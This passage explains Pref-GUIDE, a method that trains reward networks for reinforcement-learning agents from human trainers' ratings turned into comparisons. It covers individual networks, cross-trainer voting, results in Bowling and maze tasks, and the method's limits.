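The Pref-GUIDE Individual version trains a separate reward network for each person. The researchers took the agents that GUIDE had saved when human guidance ended and trained them for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. For the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the tests, the individual networks beat GUIDE's predicted ratings in all three games, but across all 50 trainers they fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparing neighbouring ratings removes slow drift, but it can't correct the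 second-to-second noise of careless rating. Using each rating in several comparisons may even teach the network more of that noise.

Pref-GUIDE Voting deals with this by combining different people's feedback. All 50 networks compare each pair of clips, and the average of their votes becomes the new label. If there are 35 votes for clip A, ten for clip B and five ties, the label is (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75. A final reward network is trained on these labels, so a narrow majority counts as weaker evidence than near-unanimity.

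Voting gave the best results in every game, both for the top 15 trainers and for all 50. In the two mazes, it beat a detailed expert-written reward based on distance and how much of the maze the agent had explored. Averaging the votes worked better than counting only which side had the majority. Training one network on everyone's comparisons did well in Bowling, but in the mazes it did worse than voting, probably because trainers contradicted one another about similar clips.

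The votes are also some reason to doubt how well the test scores reflect the reliability of people's ratings. The 15 people with the lowest scores made up 30% of the group, and their networks supplied between 29% and 30% of the winning votes in each game. If their ratings had been much less reliable, their networks should have been outvoted more often. Their agents may have done worse for another reason, such as a poorer start during the live guidance.

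*Pref-GUIDE* reused GUIDE's recordings and recruited no new people, so its results don't show how trainers would respond to an agent that learned from their votes while they were still watching. The method also doesn't help the first person who trains an agent on a new task, since there is nobody else to vote. It would suit a company that sells the same robot to many households, if the owners all want it to do the same thing.
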